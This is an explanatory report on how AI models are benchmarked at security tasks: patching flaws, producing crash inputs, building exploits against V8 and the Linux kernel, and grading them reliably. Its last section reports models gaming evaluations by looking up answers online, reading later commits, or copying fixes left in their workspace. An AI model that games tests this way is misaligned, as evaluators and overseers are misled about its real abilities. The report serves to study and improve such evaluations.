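The largest collection of AI-written patches comes from *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet at the password-manager company 1Password. It covers six serious flaws disclosed between March and May 2026, in software including Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. Each flaw needed changes in several files, functions or code paths. For each flaw, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 20 patches for every combination of nine prompts and three set-ups, which ranged from a single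 attempt to free exploration. Some prompts deliberately contained wrong information about the flaw. The team excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model seemed to have looked for the real fix.

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw cleanly | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed what the program does | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

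According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the prompt contained only checked, correct information, and fell to 15% when the information was wrong. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. A flaw in Spring AI, a Java library, let attackers have their own text evaluated as code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text but kept the unsafe evaluator, so a different input might still be evaluated as code.

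These percentages are less precise than they look. The two models graded their own patches and each other's. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, points out that the grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. It also describes an error in the answer key. The maintainers' first fix for the kernel flaw contained an off-by-one mistake, which they corrected in the next commit, but the graders treated the first fix as correct. The graders caught the mistake in 24 of the 248 patches that repeated it.

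If the graders counted all the other 224 as clean fixes, the correct figure would be about 22%, not 26%. But the post's charge of disinformation is hard to take seriously, because the post takes its evidence from the paper itself. The errors the post lists also make the models look better than they were, so they don't weaken the finding that most of these patches were bad.

The choice of flaws is a bigger limitation. The thousands of patches cover only six flaws, the results varied widely between them, and Mierczuk and colleagues picked flaws with complicated fixes. The 54% is therefore weak evidence about a one-line repair like restoring the "+ 4". The researchers also didn't have human programmers attempt the same fixes under the same conditions. The kernel maintainers' first attempt was wrong, so people might not have done much better.

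### Building tests from flawed fixes

Faulty AI-written patches suit patch-bypass tasks because builders can generate as many as they need, and a newly generated patch has no public write-up explaining how to bypass it. 1Password has released all 6,480 of its patches, but builders would still need to sort them because many repeat the same mistake and the labels are unreliable.

A patch-bypass test should include good fixes as well as bad ones, so that a model can't assume there is a flaw to find. An input that breaks the repaired program shows that a fix is bad, but it is harder to confirm that a fix is good, because a failed search for such an input may only mean that the search was too short. The kernel case suggests that test designers should try to break even the maintainers' fix before treating it as the correct answer.

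Running inputs is also a better way to grade a patch than asking a model to judge it. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers tested each patch against the PoCs from all seven teams, so a patch that blocked only its own team's input could fail. The team Shellphish ran a fuzzer on each patched program for five minutes before submitting, and all of its patches were correct. Theori's patch accuracy was 32% and FuzzingBrain's was 23%. *SoK* attributes only part of Shellphish's result to its strict filtering, since the team also patched a different mix of flaws. But five minutes of fuzzing takes little compute, and a language model that has read the fix should be able to choose inputs better than a fuzzer can.

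For flaws that cause no crash, the test needs a check for the security rule that the flaw breaks, like Garware's planted file. It also needs ordinary inputs to confirm that the program still works. Otherwise, a patch that rejects every input would pass.

*SoK* suggests that future contests could have systems attack their competitors' patches. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, already had an attack-and-defence format, but it used specially made programs. Attacking competitors' patches would give every team a reason to look for holes that a fixed set of tests misses. A patch's score would depend on how good the opponents were, so the organisers would need to keep the successful attack inputs and rerun them on every team's patch for the same flaw.

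## Grading by comparing two builds

Differential grading needs only two runs. The grader runs an input *x* on the base build and on the changed build, and writes 1 for a failure and 0 for no failure. The result is a pair:

$$D(x) = (f_{\text{base}}(x),\ f_{\text{changed}}(x))$$

Which pair earns credit depends on whether the change introduced the flaw or fixed it.

| Result | If the change introduced the flaw | If the change fixed the flaw |
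|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | Credit | No credit; the fix may have created a new flaw |
| (1,0) | No credit; the change removed some other failure | Credit |
| (0,0) | Shows nothing | Shows nothing |
| (1,1) | Probably an older, unrelated flaw | An unrelated flaw, or a fix that did not work |

Suppose the invented chat server has two older problems. It crashes on any message with an unknown type number, and its voice-message routine has always had the short check.

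| Input | Tidy-up drops the "+ 4" | Patch puts the "+ 4" back |
|---|---|---|
| 20-byte text message | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| 62-byte text message | (0,1) | (1,0) |
| 70-byte text message | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| 10-byte message of unknown type | (1,1) | (1,1) |
| 62-byte voice message | (1,1) | (1,1) |

The 70-byte message is too long for the buffer, but both versions reject it. The grader can't distinguish the last two rows, although only the voice message shows that the patch is incomplete.

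The grader also needs a definition of failure. A build with the correct check may rightly reject the 62-byte message with an error code. A grader that treated every error code as a failure would then record (1,1) and give no credit. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) counts any crash outside the harness if the program printed some output, even if no sanitizer reported the crash.

### Credit for the wrong flaw

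An update often repairs several flaws, and an input that triggers any of them gives the same (1,0) result. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) describes a case in HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text for display. The target flaw was in the code that reads one kind of font table. The input written by the model GLM-5.3 contained no such table, but instead crashed the old program in the parser for a different font format. The input passed because the newer version included a separate fix for that parser.

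To see how common this is, Ding and Wu ran GLM-5.3 once on all 1,507 CyberGym tasks. The model could test inputs on the vulnerable program but had no access to the repaired one. Its final inputs passed on 1,286 tasks (85.3%). Ding and Wu then compared each crash with the one from the reference input. They concluded that 89 of the passing inputs had triggered a different flaw, and they could not tell for 10 more. Without those 99, the pass rate falls to 78.8%.

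Some of the mismatches come from errors in the benchmark. In 110 tasks, the description and the patch both point to a different flaw from the one that causes the reference crash, so a model that follows the description may well trigger the wrong flaw. On these tasks, 28 of the 70 passing inputs triggered the wrong flaw. On tasks without this defect, 39 of 1,052 passing inputs (3.7%) also did. A language model made most of the harder comparisons and nobody has checked them independently, so 78.8% is only an estimate.

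A change can also expose an old flaw by rearranging memory. Suppose the chat server has always written 2 bytes past the end of a buffer, into unused space. A programmer then adds a variable in that space, and the same input overwrites it and crashes the program. The result is (0,1), although the mistake is older than the change. A sanitizer usually prevents this result by stopping both builds at the overrun. The flaw might even count under DARPA's rule, since the crash appears only after the change.

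### Correct inputs that earn nothing

An incomplete fix can make a correct input fail the test. In rawspeed, a library that reads camera files, the maintainers added a missing check for red and blue pixels but forgot the green ones. GLM-5.3's input triggered the target flaw in the old program, but it failed the test because it also crashed the supposedly repaired one.

In Ding and Wu's run, 149 final inputs crashed both versions, and 20 of these were wrongly denied credit because they had triggered the target flaw in the old version. Such denials were rarer than wrong credit, but they could become more common with other models because, according to the audit, the repaired version still contained some or all of the target flaw in 217 tasks (14%). Wang and colleagues had reported fewer than 20 incomplete patches, which they found by running inputs. The audit's count comes mostly from a language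 model reading code. Reviewers rechecked 25 tasks from the main group of these cases and overturned two labels.

The losses were much larger on harder targets. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six combinations of model and agent harness on 344 flaws in the Linux kernel and two browsers' JavaScript engines. A strict two-build rule would have rejected 204 (44%) of the agents' 464 confirmed successes. In some of these cases, the repaired program still crashed on a closely related flaw. In others, it ended with a harmless error code, or a technical fault stopped the test. The rule required the repaired program to exit cleanly, so interpreting error codes more carefully would save some of the 204.

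In the AI Cyber Challenge, some systems discarded correct inputs before the organisers could grade them. *SoK* describes a flaw in systemd that crashes the program only the second time it processes the input. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems tested inputs only once and rejected those that didn't crash the program.

Another flaw, in the video decoder dav1d, caused an integer overflow. The undefined-behaviour sanitizer reports this kind of error, but the usual sanitizer, which checks memory accesses, does not. Only Trail of Bits' system handled the flaw correctly. Both flaws were in full-scan challenges, but a system that works from a diff can make the same mistakes.

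### Repeating the run

Repeated runs matter most when a crash depends on chance. Suppose an old, unrelated flaw crashes either build half of the time. With one run on each build, the chance of a crash before the fix and none after it is 0.5 × 0.5, so the grader would wrongly give credit 25% of the time. If the grader runs each build *n* times and counts any crash as a failure, and the crash has probability *p* in each run, the chance of wrong credit is

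$$\bigl(1-(1-p)^n\bigr)(1-p)^n.$$

For *p* = 0.5, three runs reduce it to 11% and ten runs to 0.1%.

Lee and colleagues run each input up to three times per build, stopping at the first crash and accepting a clean result only if no run crashes. Three runs are enough for most flaws but far too few for a rare race condition. For the OpenSSH flaw, which needed about 10,000 attempts, 100 runs would have only about a 1% chance of showing the failure. A 95% chance would take roughly 30,000 runs.

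Results can also depend on whether the runs share a machine. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* replays each crash on four fresh virtual machines, so that damage from one crash can't cause the next, and requires the crash to appear at least once. But a flaw like the one in systemd depends on what the first run leaves behind, so the grader would also have to process the input twice on the same machine.

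*The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a step for checking patches. After the patch stops the failure, the tester removes the patch and confirms that the failure returns. This helps rule out a change in the test machine as the reason the failure stopped. It does not help when an update contains two fixes, because removing the update brings both flaws back.

### Deciding whether two crashes share a flaw

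A system can easily produce many inputs for the same flaw. In the AI Cyber Challenge, team Lacrosse's system generated more than 1,200 inputs for one flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. DARPA gave no extra points for duplicates but did not count them as inaccurate.

The easiest way to group crashes is to compare their *signatures*. A signature typically combines the type of error with the names of the last few functions that were running (up to three in *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*). Comparing signatures works badly when a programmer repeats a mistake. The proxy program Shadowsocks had five separate overflows in one long function, and they differed only by line number. According to *SoK*, the systems grouped crashes too coarsely to tell these overflows apart, so a system could find several and treat them as one.

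Adding line numbers would separate the five, but Ding and Wu left them out when comparing crashes because edits to a file shift its line numbers. One flaw can also produce different signatures. In one of their cases, the model's input and the reference input crashed in different places, but both crashes came from the same outdated memory address. Signatures were enough to classify 782 of the 1,435 crashes they examined. A closer review of the code for another 638 found that 425 had the same cause as the reference crash.

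DARPA also used the organisers' patches to group crashes. If a fix for one flaw stops two inputs from causing a crash, they probably trigger the same flaw, though this depends on how narrow the fix is. In Shadowsocks, some teams wrote a single patch that repaired all five overflows, so a grader using that patch would count one flaw. Whether to count a repeated mistake as one flaw or five is partly a matter of convention.

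### Language models as judges

A model judge can consider evidence that a fixed rule ignores. In SEC-bench Pro, the grader runs each input on the vulnerable, repaired and latest versions of the program. A language model then reads the outputs, the input's source code and the target's description. It decides whether the crash in the vulnerable version matches the target, and whether the other two runs point to an unrelated flaw.

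A flaw in the kernel's firewall code shows why it helps to test the third version, which is the latest one. The input caused the expected memory error in the vulnerable version, but it also crashed the repaired version because of a related flaw. The latest version handled the input safely. The two-build rule rejected this input, but the judge could accept it.

Lee and colleagues compared three graders on GPT-5.5's Linux results, which contained 106 correct successes.

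| Grader | Credited | Wrongly credited | Wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash in the vulnerable version | 116 | 10 | 0 |
| Crash in the vulnerable version, clean exit in the repaired one | 52 | 2 | 56 |
| Model judge with three versions | 102 | 3 | 7 |

Across all agents and targets, the judge wrongly accepted 4 results and wrongly rejected 13 of the 464 successes. All 17 errors were on Linux. In the browser engines, crash reports usually included the exact file and line, which made matching easy. The researchers checked the judge against their manual review, which they also used to correct it, so the comparison may not be fully independent.

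In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two security researchers labelled 50 findings without seeing the judge's decisions, and the judge agreed with them on 48. The other two were matches that the judge had rejected. With only 50 findings, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 86% to 99%. A separate review of every match the judge had accepted found one mistake.

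These results don't apply to every kind of judging. The models that graded 1Password's patches agreed with the researchers only 65.9% of the time. Matching a crash to a known flaw is probably much easier than deciding whether a patch is secure, because the judge can compare the crash with a specific answer.

### Flaws that cause no crash

A crash check suits memory errors because every program must follow the same rule, which is to read and write only within the memory set aside for the data. A sanitizer can enforce that rule without any information about the program's purpose. But a program with a missing permission check can delete a project for a user who isn't allowed to delete it, without causing a memory error. To detect that flaw, the grader needs information about who is allowed to delete what.

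The tester therefore has to write a check for each flaw. *ReproBench* (2026), a test of reproducing flaws from scratch, lists the evidence it accepts for each type of flaw. A crash is enough for a buffer overflow, but proving a flaw that lets an attacker escape the intended folder requires reading a file from the target device, such as its list of user accounts.

BountyBench, by Zhang and colleagues, applies the two-build comparison to such checks. One task uses the project-deletion flaw in a platform called Lunary. The agent gets one user's login and the identifier of another user's project. After the attack, a separate program checks the database to see whether the project is gone. The attack passes if it deletes the project in the vulnerable version but not in the patched one, which is (1,0) with "project deleted" as the failure.

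When the agent must find a flaw by itself, there is no way to know in advance what the grader should look for, so the agent submits a script that carries out an attack and reports whether it succeeded. The grader runs the script on the vulnerable version and then on a patched version for each known flaw, and gives credit if the attack fails on at least one of the patched versions. General health checks, such as whether the server is still running, would have missed the Lunary flaw.

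This method has two weaknesses. An agent that finds a new flaw gets no credit unless the attack also breaks one of the health checks, because the researchers have no patched version to compare with. The script also reports its own success, so a script that only recognised the unpatched version could in principle pass.

### Whether the model understood the flaw

A pass shows that the input works, but the model may have found it by trying many inputs. An ordinary fuzzer triggered over half of the AI Cyber Challenge's planted flaws without understanding any of them. Lee and colleagues told their agents not to use fuzzers, so that success would depend on reading the code. The agents still relied on trial and error, to very different degrees. On the 104 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 76 tests per flaw and solved 29 flaws, while GPT-5.5 averaged 18 tests per flaw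 and solved 46.

Some tests require the agent to explain the cause of the flaw. SecPRBench requires only this explanation, while the Windows kernel benchmark also requires a working input. Its model judge compares the written explanation with the evidence from the replays and rejects the whole report if they disagree, so an agent that finds a crash by chance and explains it wrongly gets no credit.

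DARPA took a different approach in the AI Cyber Challenge, where systems had to judge whether each of 13 written reports described a real flaw. Eight reports were correct and five were false. Two teams that relied mainly on a language model's judgement got 10 and 9 right, compared with the 8 they would have got by approving every report. Systems also had to justify each verdict in writing, but DARPA's rules required only that the justification not be empty.

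Systems could earn more points by bundling inputs, patches and reports that concerned the same flaw, and lost points for incorrect bundles. *SoK* reports that 91 of 99 bundles were correct. But 85 of the 99 contained only an input and a patch, and systems usually wrote the patch in response to that input, so they already had the link between the two.

A written explanation is not conclusive either, because a model can rephrase a sanitizer's crash report, which already gives the type and location of the error. A tester could instead ask for predictions about new inputs, such as which messages of 60, 61, 64 and 65 bytes will overflow the chat server's buffer after the tidy-up. A model that understands the check can answer 61 and 64 without running the program.

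## From a crash to a working exploit

An exploit has to control a memory error, which is usually much harder than triggering one with a PoC. In Anthropic's Windows test, for example, Opus 4.8 triggered 15 flaws but fully exploited none. The security company Bugcrowd writes that getting from a crash in a browser engine to full control typically takes years of specialised training and practice.

### The stages of an exploit

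An attack that corrupts memory typically goes through five stages:

1. **Reach the flaw.** The attacker gets an input to the faulty code and triggers the mistake. In the invented chat server, the 62-byte message does this.
2. **Control what it corrupts.** The sender chooses the 2 bytes that land next to the buffer.
3. **Read and write memory.** Suppose the 2 bytes change the recorded length of a neighbouring message. The server may then send back more than that message contains and reveal other parts of its memory. Exploit writers call a repeatable ability like this a *primitive*. Reading memory also helps against address shuffling, because it shows the attacker where things are.
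4. **Escape a sandbox.** A sandbox is a barrier that limits what a program, or one part of it, can touch. Many programs have none.
5. **Run code.** The attacker makes the processor carry out instructions of their choosing.

### How ExploitBench works

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) bases its test on these stages and uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives the source code and compiled program from before the fix, the compiled program from after it, the fix itself and a short description, but no PoC.

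V8 keeps a web page's JavaScript objects in a separate region of memory, called a sandbox, so that a flaw in the engine doesn't immediately give access to everything else in the process. The sandbox stays on during the test, along with the engine's other standard mitigations. Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of such a flaw, even when the flaw is already public.

The test splits exploitation into 16 capabilities in five tiers, with Tier 1 at the top.

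| Tier | Capabilities | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Run the function and the lines that the fix changed |
| 4 | 3 | Make the vulnerable build fail in a way that the fixed build does not |
| 3 | 4 | Locate and forge objects, and read and write memory, inside V8's sandbox |
| 2 | 5 | Learn where parts of the program are in memory, and read and write outside the sandbox |
| 1 | 2 | Send the processor to a chosen address, and run chosen code |

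A model has 300 turns per run, each with one round of thinking and one tool use. Lee and Brumley chose to limit turns because a time limit would penalise models on slow servers and a cost limit would penalise expensive ones. The model can submit code for grading as often as it likes and keeps credit for every capability it demonstrates, so it can develop the parts of an exploit separately. Each model gets three runs per flaw, and a capability counts if the model demonstrates it in any run.

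### Checks against luck and fixed answers

The grader uses random challenges to keep a model from passing by luck or by copying a memory address from an earlier run. To test whether the model's code can read memory, the grader puts a random number there that the code must fetch. The code must succeed in three rounds, each with a different memory layout, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address fails.

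To test code execution, the grader generates a random name and requires the exploit to assign it to the engine's main thread, which runs the JavaScript. JavaScript has no command for renaming a thread, so an exploit that succeeds must be running its own machine instructions. The results leave the program through a separate channel, so printing the expected answer earns no credit. The model can modify its own copy of V8, but the grader always uses unmodified copies.

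Lee and Brumley audited 615 runs and found 429 submissions with hard-coded addresses, none of which had earned credit. But the rule also excludes some exploits that a patient attacker could still use, since an exploit that works only half of the time will usually fail one of the three rounds.

The checks for the top three tiers run on the vulnerable build and test what the exploit can do, but they don't identify which flaw it uses. A model could therefore earn credit by exploiting a different flaw in the same old version of V8.

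### Where the first models stalled

Lee and Brumley published results for nine models in May 2026. The table covers five of them and shows the number of flaws on which each model earned at least one capability in a given tier.

| Model | Tier 4: trigger | Tier 3: inside the sandbox | Tier 2: outside it | Ran code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
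| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

All nine models reached the repaired code on at least 38 flaws. This is weak evidence of skill, because the fix shows where the code is. Many fixes also came with the maintainers' test, which can reveal part of the answer at the lower tiers. The sandbox was the main barrier, and only Mythos Preview regularly got past it.

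In a second set of runs, the test software nudged models that were stuck, stopping early or running out of turns. In these runs, Mythos Preview exploited 16 flaws to run code. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) combines both sets and reports that the model did so for 21 of 41 flaws. If these counts come from the same runs, the model exploited only 13 flaws in both sets, so chance still played a large part in which flaws it exploited.

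With the nudges, GPT-5.5 earned Tier 3 capabilities on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. When OpenAI's own coding tool replaced the standard agent harness, GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw to run code, and each run cost about a fifth as much.

Lee and Brumley argue that more turns would not have helped the weaker models much, since stalled runs ended with very different numbers of turns left. Mythos Preview first reached the repaired code after 63 turns on average, gained its first capability inside the sandbox after 139, and gained its first outside it after 206, so the 300-turn limit may well have ended some of its attempts too early. These averages also don't fit Lee and Brumley's description of each stage as taking roughly ten times as many turns as the one before.

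Success also depended on the type of flaw. The weaker models did best on flaws in V8's WebAssembly code, where a model can often understand the whole problem from a small part of the code. These models built no primitives from flaws in the compiler that speeds up frequently used JavaScript. Such flaws make the compiler produce wrong machine code, which rarely causes a crash, so a test that looks only for crashes would miss many of them. A crash is a common step towards an exploit, but an attacker can sometimes skip it. On one WebAssembly flaw, Mythos Preview could read and write memory inside the sandbox before it submitted anything that counted as a crash.

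Mythos Preview also improved on human work in at least one case. According to Cheng and colleagues, the public exploits for one flaw worked only some of the time, while the model's worked almost every time. The model's exploit followed a plan that Lee had once discussed with the developer of an earlier exploit, but they had dismissed it as too complex.

### ExploitGym starts from the crash

In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues give the model a PoC and a description of the flaw, and test whether it can turn the known crash into an attack. ExploitBench also requires the model to work out from the fix how to trigger the flaw. Testers can include the fix in ExploitGym, but by default the model sees no code change, so the default task isn't really regression-style.

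The test covers 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the ordinary programs without sanitizers, which would have stopped every exploit at its first memory error.

To succeed, the model must obtain a flag, a hidden string that it can read only by running code with rights it should not have. A model judge reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the exploit used the flaw being tested. The main test gave each model one attempt of up to two hours per flaw, with the mitigations under study off.

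| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total through the intended flaw | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 65 |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 36 |

Mythos Preview obtained 69 of its flags, and GPT-5.5 obtained 90, through a flaw other than the intended one. Usually the model found a more useful flaw near the intended one. In rarer cases, it abandoned the intended flaw as useless and searched the rest of the program, sometimes with a fuzzer. Finding other flaws is a serious skill, but exploiting them would ruin a test of whether a particular flaw is dangerous. This behavior also makes ExploitBench's lack of a similar check more worrying.

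The judge built on Claude Code, the only one used for Mythos Preview's attempts, seems fairly reliable. Two researchers reviewed 58 successful attempts, and the judge disagreed with them only in accepting 2 of the 28 exploits of unrelated flaws. At that rate, about five of the 157 successes would have been wrongly accepted.

One attempt by GPT-5.4 on a V8 flaw shows how far a PoC can be from an exploit. The PoC stopped only a special developer build with extra internal checks, and produced a harmless error message in the normal build. The model varied the kind of object it passed in until the engine read past the object's end. It expanded this into the ability to read any part of the process's memory, then redirected a function call and obtained the flag. This took 71 minutes and cost $15.80. With the mitigations back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer run code.

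Mythos Preview also benefited from more time. In separate six-hour runs, it had exploited 127 flaws after two hours and 204 by the end, while Opus 4.6 went only from 15 to 16. The two-hour count of 127 is well below the 157 from the main test, so chance or small differences in set-up can apparently shift the count by dozens.

Some models stopped before their time ran out. Opus 4.7 often did so after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. It spent an average of 14 minutes per task and succeeded on 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 spent 67 minutes and succeeded on 15. Opus 4.7 may sometimes have been right to stop, because nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable. Together, the models in the study exploited 239 of them, counting the longer runs.

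### What mitigations change

Wang and colleagues then switched the mitigations on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved. The tests used address shuffling for ordinary programs, V8 and the kernel. They also used a secret value that reveals certain overwrites before they do harm for ordinary programs, the sandbox for V8, and limits on which kernel features an ordinary user could reach for the kernel.

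| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |

Mitigations clearly help, since they stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 83% of GPT-5.5's. But these percentages probably overstate the effect, because a model that succeeded once might fail the second time by chance. To measure how often that happens, the researchers would need to rerun the solved tasks with mitigations off. They also didn't retry the unsolved tasks, some of which a model might have solved on a second attempt, even with mitigations on.

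A score with mitigations off can therefore be a poor measure of how well a model would attack a normally configured system. The choice of flaws can matter just as much. With the sandbox on, Mythos Preview ran code by exploiting 18 of ExploitBench's 41 V8 flaws (44%) but only 17 of ExploitGym's 185 (9%). ExploitBench provided the fix and allowed three runs. It also drew its flaws from a tracker of V8 exploits, while ExploitGym included many crashes found by fuzzers, which are often harder to turn into an attack.

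### Scores in late 2026

These results are already out of date. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists much higher scores. OpenAI tested its own models without their production safeguards.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | SEC-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 79.1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | not listed | 30.4% | not listed |
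| Mythos 5 | not listed | 28.4% | not listed |
| Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | not listed |

The ExploitBench scores of 78.5% and 70% are probably averages over several runs or over the 16 capabilities, since neither corresponds to a whole number of flaws out of 41. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, plots the average share of capabilities. On that measure, a model that gained every capability inside the sandbox but never escaped it would score 9 out of 16, or 56%. A blog post also titled *ExploitBench* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 capabilities, or 60%, without nudges, although it ran code on only 44% of the flaws. On either measure, Astra's 100% means that it ran code on all 41 flaws.

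OpenAI built a similar test from 20 more recently disclosed V8 flaws because scores on the earlier test could rise no further and it was concerned that Astra might have seen old flaws in training. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. OpenAI attributes Sol's low score to the 300-turn limit and reports that it reached 11.5% with looser limits. So the turn limit, which Lee and Brumley had found mostly harmless, can lower a newer model's score.

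The drop from 100% to 39% does not measure memorisation alone. The newer test gives no credit for the lower stages and requires attacks on official Chrome releases as well as V8. Some of its flaws may also be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions.

Later ExploitGym scores are hard to compare with the original ones. GPT-5.5 solved 120 of 898 tasks (13.4%) in the two-hour test. In June 2026, TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber* reported 25.95% for the same model and 39.5% for the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI removed the time limit for Astra and Sol, though it says this made little difference. The safest comparison is between Astra and Sol. If OpenAI ran all 898 tasks, Astra's 42.4% is about 381 flaws, far more than all the models in the original study exploited combined.

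SEC-bench Pro requires only a PoC, so its scores are best compared with ExploitBench's second-lowest tier, although news reports often list the two benchmarks side by side. Sol trails Astra by only 6 points at producing PoCs, but by 12 on ExploitGym and over 21 on ExploitBench. The tests use different flaws, so the gaps are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the newer model, Astra, is mainly better at the steps that follow a crash.

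### What a single score hides

In May 2026, Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 would both have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test of code execution. Scoring by stage shows a large difference between them, since Opus 4.7 had gained control inside the sandbox on 12 flaws and Haiku 4.5 on none. Counting only crashes would also have been misleading, because Opus 4.7 triggered 24 flaws and Mythos Preview 37, which looks like a moderate gap between two models of the same kind.

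Models can also improve at finding flaws and at exploiting them at different rates. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is better than its predecessor at identifying flaws but remains substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Someone deciding who should have access to a model needs to know how good it is at both. Measuring each stage also gives an earlier warning, because a model that regularly gets as far as the sandbox may need only one more improvement to get through it.

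The main objection is that stages designed for V8 may not fit other software. Forging JavaScript objects inside a walled-off region makes sense only for an engine that has both. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that their check for code execution depends on how V8 works, and that another engine would need its own check.

Some attacks don't go through these stages. In the chat server, 2 bytes are enough to make the sender an administrator. The attacker never reads memory or runs code, so the attack would rank near the bottom of a ladder like ExploitBench's, even though it fully succeeds. Lee and Brumley themselves describe attacks on web applications as essentially a single step.

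Skill at exploiting V8 also doesn't reliably predict skill at exploiting the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, which tests V8, but in ExploitGym's kernel tasks GPT-5.5 exploited 22 flaws and Mythos Preview only 12. Anyone ranking the two models on V8 alone would have misjudged which was the greater threat to Linux.

Astra shows a similar limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber, a test on real software and hardware, and none of the seven hardest. These challenges also require the model to find the flaw, which makes them harder for reasons unrelated to V8. In a separate assessment by experts, however, Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

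ExploitGym's hidden string avoids part of the problem, because testers can place one behind almost any program's defences. But testers learn nothing from it about an attempt that falls short. A test could use a hidden string to check the final result and give partial credit for a few general stages, such as triggering the flaw and controlling memory. Its builders would still have to write separate checks for each kind of software, and ExploitBench needed about 1,000 lines of added code for V8 alone.

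## Memorised answers and other shortcuts

Most of the flaws in these tests, and their answers, were public before anyone built the tests. The fix is in the project's history, and there may also be an advisory, a maintainer discussion or a working exploit. A model may have learned from any of these in training, or it may find them during the test. It can then pass without working out what the code change did.

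CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguishes between two kinds of contamination. In *training data contamination*, the answer was in the model's training data. In *solution contamination*, the model finds the answer while it works, for example on a website or in a leftover file. An evaluator can prevent solution contamination by changing the test environment, but cannot remove what a model has already learned.

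Which memorised answers would help a model depends on what the task gives it. If the task starts from a fix, only a remembered proof of concept (PoC), write-up or exploit would help. If it starts from the change that introduced the flaw, remembering the later fix would practically give the model the answer.

### How the answers leak

Commit messages are the mildest leak. They clearly helped the stronger model in Pu and colleagues' Linux tests, but real attackers can read them too, so a test of N-day attacks can reasonably include them. They are a bigger problem in a test of whether a model can spot the chat server's bad tidy-up, because if the project's later history contains the message "restore header size lost in tidy-up", the model can identify the flaw by reading that message.

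A copy of a project normally includes its whole history, and a model with a command line can search it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of ordinary programming bugs, CAISI saw Claude Opus 4 search the history and find a later commit that changed the tests for its task. CAISI found no case of a model reading the actual solution this way. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley end the history at the fix, which the model is given anyway.

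The maintainers' own test can reveal even more. Programmers often add a test with a fix to catch the flaw if it returns, and this test may contain the crashing input. When Wang and colleagues built ExploitGym, the inputs from Google's fuzzers were private, so they recovered PoCs for V8 flaws from the tests that came with the fixes. A model that receives a complete diff can likewise copy a PoC from the test instead of writing one.

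A model with internet access can search for the answer. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the solution online, and one in which o3 did. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI left internet access on so that models could install software, and on 2 of 498 tasks o3 used it to read a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix.

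Those numbers are small, but the effect can be much larger. Endor Labs, a security company, gave coding agents access to both the project history and the web. In the most extreme case, it confirmed cheating on 163 of 200 tasks, which raised the raw security score from 1.5% to 64%. A score can therefore consist almost entirely of looked-up answers, although a worst case from a company that sells security products doesn't show what is typical. Endor Labs also found agents copying the fix from a repaired version of the code that was still in their workspace.

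The name of a well-known flaw may be enough to lead a model to reproduce a memorised answer. The AI Cyber Challenge's Log4Shell task carried this risk, and ExploitBench's prompt includes each flaw's public identifier. Running the same tasks with and without the identifier would show how much it helps.

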